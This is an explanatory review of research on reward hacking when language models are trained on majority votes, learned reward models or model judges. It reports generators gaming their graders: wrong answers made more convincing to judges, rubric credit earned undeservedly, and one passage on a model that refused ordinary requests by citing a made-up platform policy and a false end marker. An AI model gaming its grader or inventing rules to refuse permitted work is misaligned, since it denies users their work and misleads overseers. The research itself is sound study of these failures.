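The average reward in the training log equals the probability in the second column, so the log looks the same whether the model is learning the answer or unlearning it.

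If the KL penalty always referred to the original model, instead of to a starting point that moves at each step, the optimum would stay at 0.64 however long training went on, provided that the majority answer stayed the same. A strong penalty of that kind would limit both the gain and the damage. He et al. tried a penalty with β at only 0.005, which delayed the eventual collapse by about 40 steps. The formula suggests why it did so little. At that value, the majority answer's weight is multiplied by e^200, so the optimum puts almost all the probability on that answer.

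Their theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that p rises at every step. Under these assumptions, p converges to 1 and the remaining gap, 1 − p, shrinks geometrically at a rate of e^(−1/β). The exact update behaves this way because it multiplies the odds against the majority answer by e^(−1/β), which is 0.37 in the example. The gap goes from 0.60 to 0.36, 0.17 and 0.07, and the ratio of each gap to the previous one gets closer to 0.37.

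But an increase at every step doesn't guarantee convergence to 1. If p went from 0.40 to 0.45 and then to 0.475, each time covering half the remaining distance to 0.50, it would rise forever and never pass 0.50. The proof in the appendix relies on a stronger assumption, that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the exact solution. Then p does converge to 1, though more slowly than with exact updates. If each update covers a tenth of the distance, the gap eventually shrinks by about 6 per cent per step instead of 63. This assumption can fail if the learning rate decays towards zero, as it does in Zuo and colleagues' recipe.

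He et al. checked the assumptions by training on four mathematics problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answer's share of the samples rose from 7–15 per cent to more than 98 per cent within 50 steps, and the majority answer never changed.

Their main experiments used only eight samples per vote, so luck played a part. For the coat, if the remaining 20 per cent of answers are scattered, £48 beats £50 outright in about 20 per cent of groups of eight, but in only about 3 per cent of groups of 64. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the variation caused by drawing a limited number of samples from the bias that remains when the model's most probable answer is wrong. They point out that this bias generally can't be identified without outside supervision. Drawing more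 samples reduces the variation, but on a problem like the coat it makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

Most proposed fixes deal with the variation. Wang, Wang and colleagues make smaller updates on questions where the vote is unreliable. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that a vote discards the spread of the answers, so a 5–3 split and an 8–0 split produce the same label. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only under strict conditions and also labels some answers as wrong. None of these methods would help with a mistake the model makes 90 per cent of the time. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the vote share of a popular wrong answer grows from round to round, and uses an external tool to check the answers. This can correct a confident mistake because the tool's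 calculation does not depend on the model's preferences.

### Early gains, then collapse

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, in two separate runs. One run rewarded answers that matched the model's majority vote, and the other rewarded correct answers. On three sets of competition problems, the vote-trained model at first matched or beat the model trained on correct answers. It then fell behind, as its accuracy dropped while its vote reward kept rising. This is a case of reward hacking, even though no judge graded the answers.

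They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples for five different rewards. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. With the most stable combination, collapse came at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

The rewards failed in different ways. Multiplying the token probabilities together favours short responses, because every extra token lowers the product, and the model's answers became too brief. Averaging over tokens removes that incentive, but a model can then raise its average by repeating text that it finds easy to predict. Majority voting declined more slowly, as did self-certainty, which rewards next-token distributions for being far from uniform. He and colleagues conclude that every method eventually fails, but in their appendix, self-certainty stayed stable with every number of samples they tried, while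 improving very little.

Whether training collapsed depended on the number of training problems. Each run lasted 600 steps and used a subset of between 32 and 16,384 problems. Runs with 128 problems or fewer stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. Repeating the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems under three random seeds gave the same result. Training on the 40 problems of a single competition was also stable, which helps explain why test-time training has looked so promising.

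Training can be stable even when the labels are wrong. In one run, He and colleagues chose 32 training problems on which the starting model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, the majority answer was wrong on all 32, yet accuracy improved on two other sets of problems. Since correct labels can't explain this gain, the model may have learned to format its answers properly, or become more decisive on problems where it already favored the right answer. A control run with random rewards would help show how much of the gain depended on the votes.

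To see what happens to a single problem, He and colleagues trained the same model on 25 problems separately, using the log-probability reward. In 22 runs, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred, whether right or wrong. In the other three, the model's greedy answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. They also report that training on any one of six problems with mostly wrong rewards corrected the model's answers to two problems outside the training set. But these were the same two problems that had gone from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly. Their answers may have been unusually easy to change, so the result is weak evidence about a typical unseen problem.

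### Problems that share weights

If training only moved the model's answers to each problem towards the first majority answer for that problem, accuracy would settle at the accuracy of the starting model's majority vote. In actual runs, accuracy goes both above and below that level.

Zuo and colleagues found that trained models beat the majority vote of the models they started from. He and colleagues report that, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the majority answer from 1,024 samples of the starting model was right on 50.8% of problems, while a single sample from the trained model was right 68.1% of the time. They label these as AIME 2024 results, but that is probably a mistake, because Zuo and colleagues report the same trained-model score for AMC, an easier competition. The model votes again at each training step, so what it learns on one problem can change the majority answer on another from wrong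 to right.

The unfavourable side appears in reward accuracy, which He and colleagues define as the share of samples for which the vote reward agrees with the gold reward. If the model's initial majority answer were right on 30 per cent of the problems, and training made the model converge on that answer for every problem, reward accuracy would end at 30 per cent. In many runs it fell below 1 per cent, which means that the model had become nearly unanimous and wrong on almost every problem, including those where its first majority answer was right.

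Ding's explanation is that the problems share the network's weights. In a simplified model with N two-answer problems, the log-odds on problem i are zᵢ = uᵢ + λv. The number uᵢ belongs to that problem alone, v is common to all of them, and λ sets the strength of the coupling. In a language model, v could be a taste for short answers or for a particular number. The average change in zᵢ is

dzᵢ/dt = (η/N) × F(zᵢ) + ηλ² × ⟨F⟩

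where η is the learning rate, F(zᵢ) is the push that voting gives problem i towards its own majority answer, and ⟨F⟩ is the average push over all problems. The first term shrinks as N grows, because each problem gets a smaller share of the training. The second does not shrink, because v collects the signal from every problem.

If half the problems lean one way and half the other, their pushes cancel and ⟨F⟩ is zero. Random sampling upsets the balance slightly. While most problems are undecided, the imbalance grows. With three samples per vote, a problem counts as undecided until its leading answer has a probability of about 79 per cent. Once the problems are confident, the imbalance fades. Adding problems slows the growth of confidence on each one and gives the imbalance more time to build up, so there is a critical number

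N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

above which all the problems end with the same answer. Here δ is the size of the initial imbalance, and G is larger for models that start out less confident. In simulations with λ at 0.1 and a leading probability of 62 per cent, the critical number was about 536. Above it, the vote reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80 per cent to 50, which is chance.

The critical number of 536 is close to the threshold in He and colleagues' experiments only by coincidence, because Ding chose λ freely. Doubling λ would cut the critical number to less than a quarter of its value.

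Ding's experiment with a small Transformer (the type of network behind language models) is better evidence for the mechanism than the experiments on dataset size, because it is a causal test and they were not. The network received six digits and had to output whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. One version took the network's output for the original order and subtracted its output with the two halves swapped, which cancelled any shift common to all inputs. None of that version's runs collapsed. When Ding added a shared bias back, collapse returned, and when the bias was strong, virtually every run collapsed.

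The theory is less successful at predicting which runs will fail. For one network it indicated almost no initial risk, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed. Overall, its best predictions were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. A bonus for keeping the two answers balanced prevented the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled on a balanced rule unrelated to the task. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so the strength of the coupling in He and colleagues' runs is unknown. Their own explanation is that training on a few problems changes the model only locally. In support, they found that a run on 512 problems moved the model about twice as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as a run on 32.

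### Collapse as a test of the generator

He et al. use the failure to predict how much a model would gain from training on the correct answers. They train the model on majority votes and record the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1 per cent. Across seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those whose accuracy took longer to drop gained more when trained on the correct answers. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training and predicted the gains better than pass@k did.

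If this holds up, it is an easy way to estimate how much a generator could gain under a perfect grader. But the evidence is thin. With fast-collapse settings, three models failed between steps 14 and 22 and four between steps 112 and 195, so much of the correlation could come from the difference between these two clusters. The test also needs an answer key, although He and colleagues present it as not needing one, because they define reward accuracy by comparing the vote with the correct answers. A version without a key would have to detect collapse in some other way, perhaps from a sudden loss of variety in the answers.

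### When the model checks its answers

The main contrary case in He and colleagues' work uses Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines a few given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base trained on 4,000 puzzles. After writing an expression, the model used a second prompt to check whether the expression used each number exactly once and reached the target. Accuracy on new puzzles kept improving and ended well above that of runs with the log-probability reward. Reward accuracy dipped around step 200, as the generator began to exploit the checker's mistakes, then recovered and stayed above 50 per cent.

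He and colleagues seem to have used the model's own verdicts as the reward, but their wording leaves some doubt because they mention a ground-truth scoring program just before listing the three rewards they compare. The appendix includes the checking prompts but doesn't resolve this. Two details suggest that the program only supplied the gold reward for the comparison run and measured the results. The paper elsewhere describes the self-check as the "proxy reward used during training", and reward accuracy was not 100 per cent throughout, which it would have been if the program had provided the rewards.

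On that reading, Countdown is an example of the generation-verification gap, since checking an expression takes only a few sums. He and colleagues class the method as an external reward, along with compilers and proof checkers, whose reliability does not change as the generator improves. But a model doing the arithmetic is not guaranteed to stay equally reliable. The base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, whereas an instruction-tuned version of the 1.7-billion-parameter model succeeded with both and rose from just over 60 per cent to more than 80. The comparison also leaves out majority voting, which had outlasted the log-probability reward in the earlier experiments, so it does not show that checking beats voting on this task.

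Moral arguments contain no arithmetic to check. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had a small Gemma 4 model argue 156 dilemmas from classic novels and then compare its own arguments in pairs. The model judged each pair in both orders, and a preference that changed with the order counted as a tie. The model was judging its own arguments rather than taking a vote, but the results still bear on whether agreement can stand in for correctness. After training, the model changed its verdict on ambiguous dilemmas in 6.6% of cases when the options swapped places, down from 14.3%. However, its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted the user's framing of a problem more often. Each configuration was run only once, although two variants of the training also improved consistency without improving judgment. The trained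 model was also less consistent when grading arguments written by people. Its preference depended on their order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

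## What happens when a language model judge supplies the reward?

A judge assesses each answer on its own, so a wrong answer doesn't earn a reward merely by being common, though it can still earn one by looking right. Developers trained models against learned graders before they used language models as judges, and the main finding from that work is that true quality rises with training for a while and then falls.

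### The rise and fall of true reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because they needed judgments too often to rely on people. The model chose between pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised a generator against a small model's scores and treated the large model's score as the true, or "gold", reward.

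They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling involves no training: the generator writes n answers and the grader keeps the one with the highest score. The other method was reinforcement learning. Under both, the gold reward rose and then fell while the small model's score continued to climb. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator, they fitted these curves:

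best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The number α sets how fast the gold reward climbs at first, and β sets how strongly the grader's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gold reward is α²/4β, so halving β doubles both the distance at which the gold reward peaks and its value there. Gao and colleagues chose both formulas because they fitted the data and did not derive them from a theory. They settled on the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, but it also predicted the results up to 60,000.

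Larger reward models had a smaller β. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same distance for both. In this experiment, the turning point therefore depended much more on the grader than on the generator, though only two generator sizes were compared. Adding a KL penalty gave no advantage, because it had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping the run early.

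The "gold" reward here also came from a language model, one in the same GPT-3 family as the graders under test. Any mistake the large model shared with the small ones therefore counted as correct. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out the mismatch between the labels and what people want.

Later work has extended the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the turning point as a function of the number of human comparisons used to train the grader, and examines how far a developer with a given number of comparisons should optimise.

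### Why random errors don't make quality fall

It would be natural to blame the fall on noise in the grader's scores, but ordinary noise can't cause it. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove this for a simple model of best-of-N sampling. Let G be an answer's true quality and P its score from the grader. Both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is ρ. If we draw N answers and keep the one with the highest score, then

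expected true quality = ρ × expected highest score among N

The proof takes a few lines. When two such quantities have correlation ρ, we can write

G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) × Z

where Z is noise that has nothing to do with P. Picking the highest P tells us nothing about Z, so Z still averages zero for the chosen answer and only the first term is left. A perfect grader has ρ = 1, so a grader with correlation ρ passes on exactly the fraction ρ of a perfect grader's gain. The best of 16 answers is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and a grader with ρ = 0.5 would deliver 0.88 of that 1.77. Matching the perfect grader would take nearly 3,000 answers instead of 16.

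But the expected highest score keeps growing with N, roughly as √(2 ln N), and as long as ρ is positive, true quality grows with it. Gao and colleagues make a similar argument about their own curves. Independent noise makes the gold reward lag behind the grader's score, but it can't by itself make the gold reward fall. They attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the grader may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

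A fall therefore requires errors that selection can pick out. Suppose a grader scores answers perfectly except for one in a thousand, which contains a trick that earns it a score of 5 although its true quality is only average. The correlation between score and true quality is still about 0.99. The table compares the true quality that the formula predicts with the true quality of the answers this grader would select.

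| Answers to choose from | Predicted from the correlation | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 2.48 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.20 | 1.19 |
| 5,000 | 3.63 | 0.02 |

The trick that fools the grader hardly ever appears among 16 answers but almost always appears among 5,000, and when it appears, the grader always picks it. A test of the grader on a few hundred ordinary answers might not include the trick.

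Correlation was also a poor guide in Reddy M and Karmakar's experiments. In a simulated programming task, a learned grader with a correlation of about 0.50 achieved 0.32 of what a perfect grader did when choosing among 4,096 programs. In a smaller version of the task, true quality peaked at around 512 programs and then fell, but in the larger version it only levelled off. So exploitable errors don't necessarily make quality fall within a given budget.

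They also had Claude Haiku 4.5 write Python programs and judge them without running them. When it chose between two programs, its choice had a true score 84 per cent as high as a perfect grader's choice would have had. With 32 programs to choose from, this fell to 73 per cent. For a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell from 86 to 82 per cent, a drop that could have been chance.

### Self-play that made errors more convincing

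Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, gives the clearest demonstration of what training can do to a judge. (This is not the Zhou who led the driving study.) In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems from GSM8K and also judged its own answers. Each iteration had four steps:

1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 training questions.
2. The same model, prompted to act as a strict grader, scores each answer from 0 to 1. It sees the question, the final answer and some working, but no correct answer. A score of 0.5 or more counts as acceptance.
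3. For each question, the training code pairs an accepted answer with a rejected one.
4. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the methods that need no separate reward model, makes the accepted answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

Zhou then compared the model's final answers on 1,319 held-out test questions with the correct answers, which neither the generator nor the judge ever sees.

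Over two iterations, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 71.6 to 93.8 per cent, while accuracy went from 20.9 to 20.2 per cent. These are averages over three runs, which differed little. Among wrong answers, acceptance rose from 65 to 91 per cent. The wrong answers that passed after training were neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong. They were also shorter on average than those that had passed before, so the generator had not simply learned to write more.

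Zhou also ran the loop with the correct answers as the reward and everything else unchanged. The judge's acceptance rate rose roughly in step with accuracy, which increased by about 3 points. This rules out the training algorithm as the cause of the inflation, which came from optimising against the judge.

Zhou tested whether the model had only learned the quirks of one judge by giving the same answers to other judges that were not used in training. The table shows how many of the wrong answers each judge accepted in one of the runs.

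| Judge | Start of self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the generator's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Jury of three families, all must accept | 44% | 55% |

The jury consisted of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, Llama and Gemma. In the run shown, it accepted 55 per cent of wrong answers, hardly fewer than the 57 per cent its strictest member accepted alone. If the three had erred independently, they would have unanimously accepted about 47 per cent. Over all three runs, the jury averaged 65 per cent. When the jury supplied the reward, the share of its generator's wrong answers that it accepted rose from 41 to 73 per cent, and the share accepted by the 14-billion-parameter judge, which was not on the jury, rose from 56 to 85 per cent.

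Zhou proposes that all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. If every judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer, then so is any jury in which an extra vote to accept never counts against the answer. On this account, training makes wrong answers look more plausible to every judge. The explanation fits the results, but Zhou did not measure plausibility directly. The judges' acceptances of wrong answers were only moderately correlated (coefficients of 0.29 to 0.38).

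### How large the gap can get

The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and true accuracy is the share of answers that are wrong but accepted, minus the share that are right but rejected. With accuracy *a*, it is

gap = false-positive rate × (1 − *a*) − (1 − true-positive rate) × *a*

The second term can only reduce the gap, and the false-positive rate can't exceed 1, so

gap ≤ 1 − *a*

In the main experiment, the generator was right 21 per cent of the time, so the gap could be at most 79 points. It reached 73.5. With an 8-billion-parameter model, which was right 32 per cent of the time on a smaller set of questions, the gap was 62 points out of a possible 68.

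Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but no experiment could break it if *a* is the current accuracy, because a judge can't accept more than 100 per cent of answers. The bound could fail if *a* is instead the starting accuracy and accuracy drops during training. The experiment found that training left accuracy almost unchanged and brought the gap close to its maximum, neither of which follows from the arithmetic alone.

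A small gap doesn't show that the judge is reliable, either. When the generator was allowed to reason, it got 84 per cent of problems right, so there were few wrong answers for the judge to accept. The gap after self-play was therefore only 9 points, even though the judge accepted 54 per cent of the wrong answers.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou told the judge to solve each problem itself before scoring and to reject the answer if in doubt, but it still accepted 71.9 per cent of the wrong answers in a sample of 128 questions. In a stricter procedure, the judge could still see the candidate answer but had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and only a match counted as acceptance. This cut the false positive rate to 1.2 per cent. When the candidate answer was hidden altogether, the rate was nearly the same on the full test set, and the judge accepted 97 per cent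 of the correct answers.

This procedure has a bound too. A wrong answer passes only if the judge has written the same wrong answer, which means that the judge has got the problem wrong. Therefore

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's accuracy on those problems

Qwen3-4B solved 93 per cent of the problems when it worked alone, so its false-positive rate should be at most 7 per cent if it solves each problem independently of the candidate answer. The judge that was only told to recompute had a rate ten times that. Zhou infers that its solution depended on the candidate answer, an effect known as anchoring. If seeing £50 for the coat makes the judge more likely to write £50, its accuracy when working alone no longer limits its false-positive rate.

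A judge that solves the problem without seeing the candidate answer can still make its own mistakes. A judge that wrongly answers £50 in half of its own attempts will accept a candidate answer of £50 half the time, whether or not it saw that answer first.

Anchoring may not explain all of the improvement, because part of it could have come from extra reasoning. Qwen3-4B answered only 21 per cent of the problems correctly when it had to reply without reasoning, so a judge that solves 93 per cent must be working them out. The ordinary judge had little room to do so, since its output was limited to 256 tokens and its instructions listed the score before the explanation. Zhou writes that the two judges differed only in whether they committed to an answer first, but the appendix doesn't give the commit-first judge's token limit in the main experiment. A comparison with equal reasoning budgets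 would separate the two explanations.

The remedy depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. Zhou tested this on recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, where a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs per problem and each judge picked one. When the same model was the judge, having to commit to its own solution first widened the gap between its verdicts and the unit tests from 59 to 64 points, presumably because its solutions were mostly wrong. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, the gap narrowed from 38 to 23 points, which still leaves much more error than on school mathematics.

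### What limits the result

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low in the main experiment by switching off the generator's reasoning and making it reply in a fixed format. Under these restrictions it solved about 20 per cent of problems that it could otherwise solve 93 per cent of the time. This is a sensible way to produce many wrong answers on a familiar task, but few developers would train a generator like that. With normal reasoning, models started at 76 to 88 per cent accuracy and the gaps were 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the judge slightly underestimated the model.

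Harder tasks can produce low accuracy without any artificial restriction. On the programming problems, the small model reasoned normally and still failed most of the time. Raising the number of candidate programs from one to 16 widened the gap between the judge's verdict and the unit tests from 20 to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27 to 29 per cent. This experiment involved selection without training, but it suggests that the problem is most serious where a generator works near the limit of its ability, which is also where developers most want a training signal.

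The effect doesn't always appear. Zhou repeated the self-play experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both generator and judge, again with accuracy held to about 24 per cent. In three runs, acceptance rose from 65 per cent to between 81 and 86 per cent with no real change in accuracy. In the other two, acceptance stayed level or fell slightly. The runs differed only in their random seed, so whether the generator learned to exploit the judge's weakness depended partly on chance.

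For the question of ceilings, the study's most important limitation is that its remedy didn't raise accuracy. Basing the reward on the judge's own independent answer kept false positives at or near zero in every run, but the generator got no better at mathematics. Even basing the reward on the correct answers raised accuracy by only about 3 points. With this short recipe, the generator was therefore already close to its ceiling, and a better grader could have helped very little. Zhou shows convincingly that a judge's reward can stop tracking the truth, but gives much weaker evidence that the judge was limiting the generator.

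### Rubrics under a weak and a strong grader

A task on which the generator does improve is a better test for a grader ceiling. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on open-ended medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as mentioning a particular risk. The grader marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the answer met.

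Two graders supplied the rewards in separate runs with identical settings. A panel of three frontier models, which took no part in training, agreed with the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, on 83 per cent of medical criteria and with the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, on 92 per cent.

Mahmoud and colleagues also scored the medical models on HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Under the weak grader, the score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of what training had gained. The weak grader's reward rose throughout, so a developer could not have seen from the training log that it was time to stop at step 200. Under the strong grader, the HealthBench score rose to 0.319 at step 350 and then stayed roughly level. The same generator with the same settings thus scored higher with a better grader, as expected if the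 grader sets the limit, although each configuration was run only once.

To see what the generator was learning, the study counted how many of the criteria the training grader had newly credited since the last checkpoint were rejected by the whole panel. In the medical run with the weak grader, the share rose from 39 to 65 per cent, so by the end most of the new credit was undeserved. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. Larger generators, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned higher scores from the panel when trained with the weak grader, but their share of undeserved credit also grew by about 25 points.

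Training magnified the difference between the graders. On the untrained model's answers, the weak grader gave undeserved credit two to four times as often as the strong one, depending on the subject. Over the training runs, it did so about seven times as often. The two measures differ, because the first uses the panel's majority and the second requires unanimity. But selection should widen the gap, since the generator moves towards answers that the grader wrongly credits.

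Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, so an answer could pass if it gave a drug's dose but left out the required warning. They also credited claims that an answer implied but never made, and accepted statements on roughly the right topic in place of the specific point.

Even if the grader had applied the rubric flawlessly, the rubric itself would have been a problem. The panel compared the model trained under the strong grader with the untrained one. It preferred the trained model on 86 per cent of medical prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78 per cent when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they were also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90 per cent of the rubric's weight rewarded the presence of something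 and under 9 per cent went to avoiding errors or other faults, so the generator learned to include more.

Three-quarters of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics also rewards responses for including something, so the rise in scores under the strong grader may partly reflect the same habit of adding material. This bias is less likely to explain the fall under the weak grader, since it would tend to hide a decline.

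### Judges that reason before scoring

Besides giving a grader a rubric that tells it what to look for, researchers can let it think for longer. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that reason before giving a score with judges that score at once. Following Gao and colleagues' design, the study used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, which scored about 164,000 answers. Qwen3 judges of various sizes learned to reproduce its scores. Three small generators then trained for up to 1,200 steps on rewards from these judges.

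When the judges scored without reasoning first, the generators earned close to the maximum reward while their scores from the gold judge fell. This happened with judges of every size from 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters. With larger judges, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and fell later, as Gao and colleagues had found with larger reward models. With the reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores kept rising, and they rose steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps.

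Liu and colleagues then read the answers and found that a Llama generator with 8 billion parameters, trained against a reasoning judge half its size, had learned to refuse almost any request. When a user asked for 350 words on habits for success, it responded that platform policy forbade writing essays. It then printed a false end-of-response marker, a made-up policy against that request and a note praising the refusal. All 100 answers they inspected used this strategy. The gold judge gave such answers high scores even after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions to warn against them.

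The trick also worked on a judge that was not part of the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a reference model's, the refusing Llama won about 90 per cent of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. The trick worked less well on the benchmark's harder general prompts, where the model scored 39 per cent.

The reasoning judges thus produced generators that earned high scores from the gold judge without necessarily giving good answers. The gold judge was meant to serve as the ground truth, but the generators could fool it too. The divergence that revealed reward hacking under the other judges never appeared here, so people discovered the problem only by reading the answers.

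A judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers did not predict the outcome. The table shows this agreement, with 100 being perfect.

| Judge that supplied the reward | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's score for the generator |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores at once | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| 14B, scores at once with a rubric | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| 8B, reasons, never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Rises, then falls |
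| 4B, reasons, learned from the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, reasons, learned from the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

The judge with the highest agreement failed, while a much smaller one with lower agreement succeeded by the gold judge's standard. Judges that reasoned but hadn't learned from the gold judge's reasoning also failed. One possible explanation is that the small judge learned the gold judge's errors along with its reasoning, so both overrated the same answers. Liu and colleagues didn't test this, but they found that judges trained on longer reasoning produced generators with higher gold scores. This could be because those judges were better or because they copied the gold judge more closely.

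### Why checking worked on integrals

Some models have improved with a judge as the only source of reward. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (RLSR; Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025), Qwen 2.5 7B practised integration problems and a fixed copy of the same model judged the answers. The trained model scored 43 per cent on the 2025 qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. Simonds and colleagues report this as an improvement of 8 per cent over the base model and just above GPT-4o's 42 per cent.

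In a second experiment, GPT-4o judged a different generator, a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that had learned to reason by training on DeepSeek's output. This generator improved from 50 to 67 per cent, although GPT-4o itself scored only 42 per cent on the same exam. A judge evidently doesn't have to be better at a task than the generator it trains.

These results warrant some caution. The exam has only 20 questions, so an 8-percentage-point gain amounts to fewer than two questions. The 9,000 practice problems were variants of the exam's own questions, so the scores may not carry over to other integrals. The larger, 17-point gain is more persuasive, and Simonds and colleagues marked the final answers by hand so that better formatting alone wouldn't raise the scores.

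These judges probably held up when Zhou's did not mainly because of the task. Finding an integral can take ingenuity, but checking one only requires differentiating the answer, which follows fixed rules, and comparing the result with the original function. A GSM8K word problem has no such shortcut, and the surest way to check an answer is usually to solve the problem again.

Simonds and colleagues also gave their judge only the final answer between designated tags, so the generator couldn't raise its reward with a persuasive explanation. Zhou's judge received the working as well. The weights of Simonds's judge never changed, so its standards couldn't drift during training, but any weaknesses it had also stayed fixed for the generator to exploit.

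The grading prompt also mattered a great deal. On Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle from the previous section, Simonds and colleagues tried four prompts with Qwen 2.5 7B as its own judge. All four worked early in training, but the generator learned to exploit three of them. The fourth, the most explicit, led to about the same improvement as a program that checked the answers exactly. The researchers arrived at it by revising the prompt to reduce false positives, and they used the exact checker to see which prompts failed. The checker therefore influenced the choice of prompt, though it did not supply the rewards. A developer working on legal advice would have no such program to identify bad prompts. GPT-4o was much less sensitive to the wording, so stronger judges may need less of this help.

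The judge made mistakes even on integrals. In a preliminary run on simpler ones, it wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected about 10 per cent of answers, and its false-positive rate rose slowly during training, but the generator kept improving. Some of the apparent false positives were correct answers in a format that the checking program couldn't read. Errors at that rate may do little harm if they are scattered. In Zhou's experiment, by contrast, the judge accepted 65 per cent of wrong answers from the start, so the generator didn't have to search for mistakes that passed.

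The self-judged integration run eventually levelled off at 43 per cent. Simonds and colleagues suspect that the judge caused the plateau, because they never updated it, and they suggest training the judge alongside the generator. But they report no run on those exam problems with an exact checker supplying the reward, so the generator's own limit could equally explain the plateau.

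## Do graders with similar training share errors, and does the trained model inherit them?

Language models share more errors than their accuracy alone would predict, and judges tend to give higher scores to models that make the same errors they do. When such a judge is used to train a generator, a single wrong verdict mostly affects the question it was given on, but repeated wrong verdicts on one kind of question can change how the generator treats questions it never trained on. There is much less evidence that shared training data causes the overlap in models' errors.

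### Three ways to favour one's own kind

A judge can favour similar models for three reasons. It may prefer a familiar style, such as numbered steps with the result in bold. It may make the same factual errors, so a judge that would wrongly calculate £50 for the coat accepts £50 from the generator. Or the generator may have been trained on the judge's answers, so the judge rewards text derived from its own output. This training may also cause the other two, since a model that copies another's text can pick up both its style and its mistakes.

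A judge's style preferences and factual errors affect training differently. If all eight answers to a question have the layout the judge prefers, they get the same bonus, which cancels out within the group. A judge's mistake about percentages doesn't cancel out, because only some of the answers contain the same mistake. A preference for a layout can therefore inflate a model's leaderboard score without training the model to make errors.

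### Text that descends from the judge

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of relatedness between the model that writes the training text and the judge. It distinguishes three relationships: the two are the same model, one was fine-tuned from the other or trained on its output, or both belong to the same family, like two versions of GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. For each set of answers, Li and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of pretrained Mistral 7B and one of pretrained Qwen 2.5 14B. The same three models that wrote the answers then judged the fine-tuned models in pairs on two benchmarks of open-ended questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

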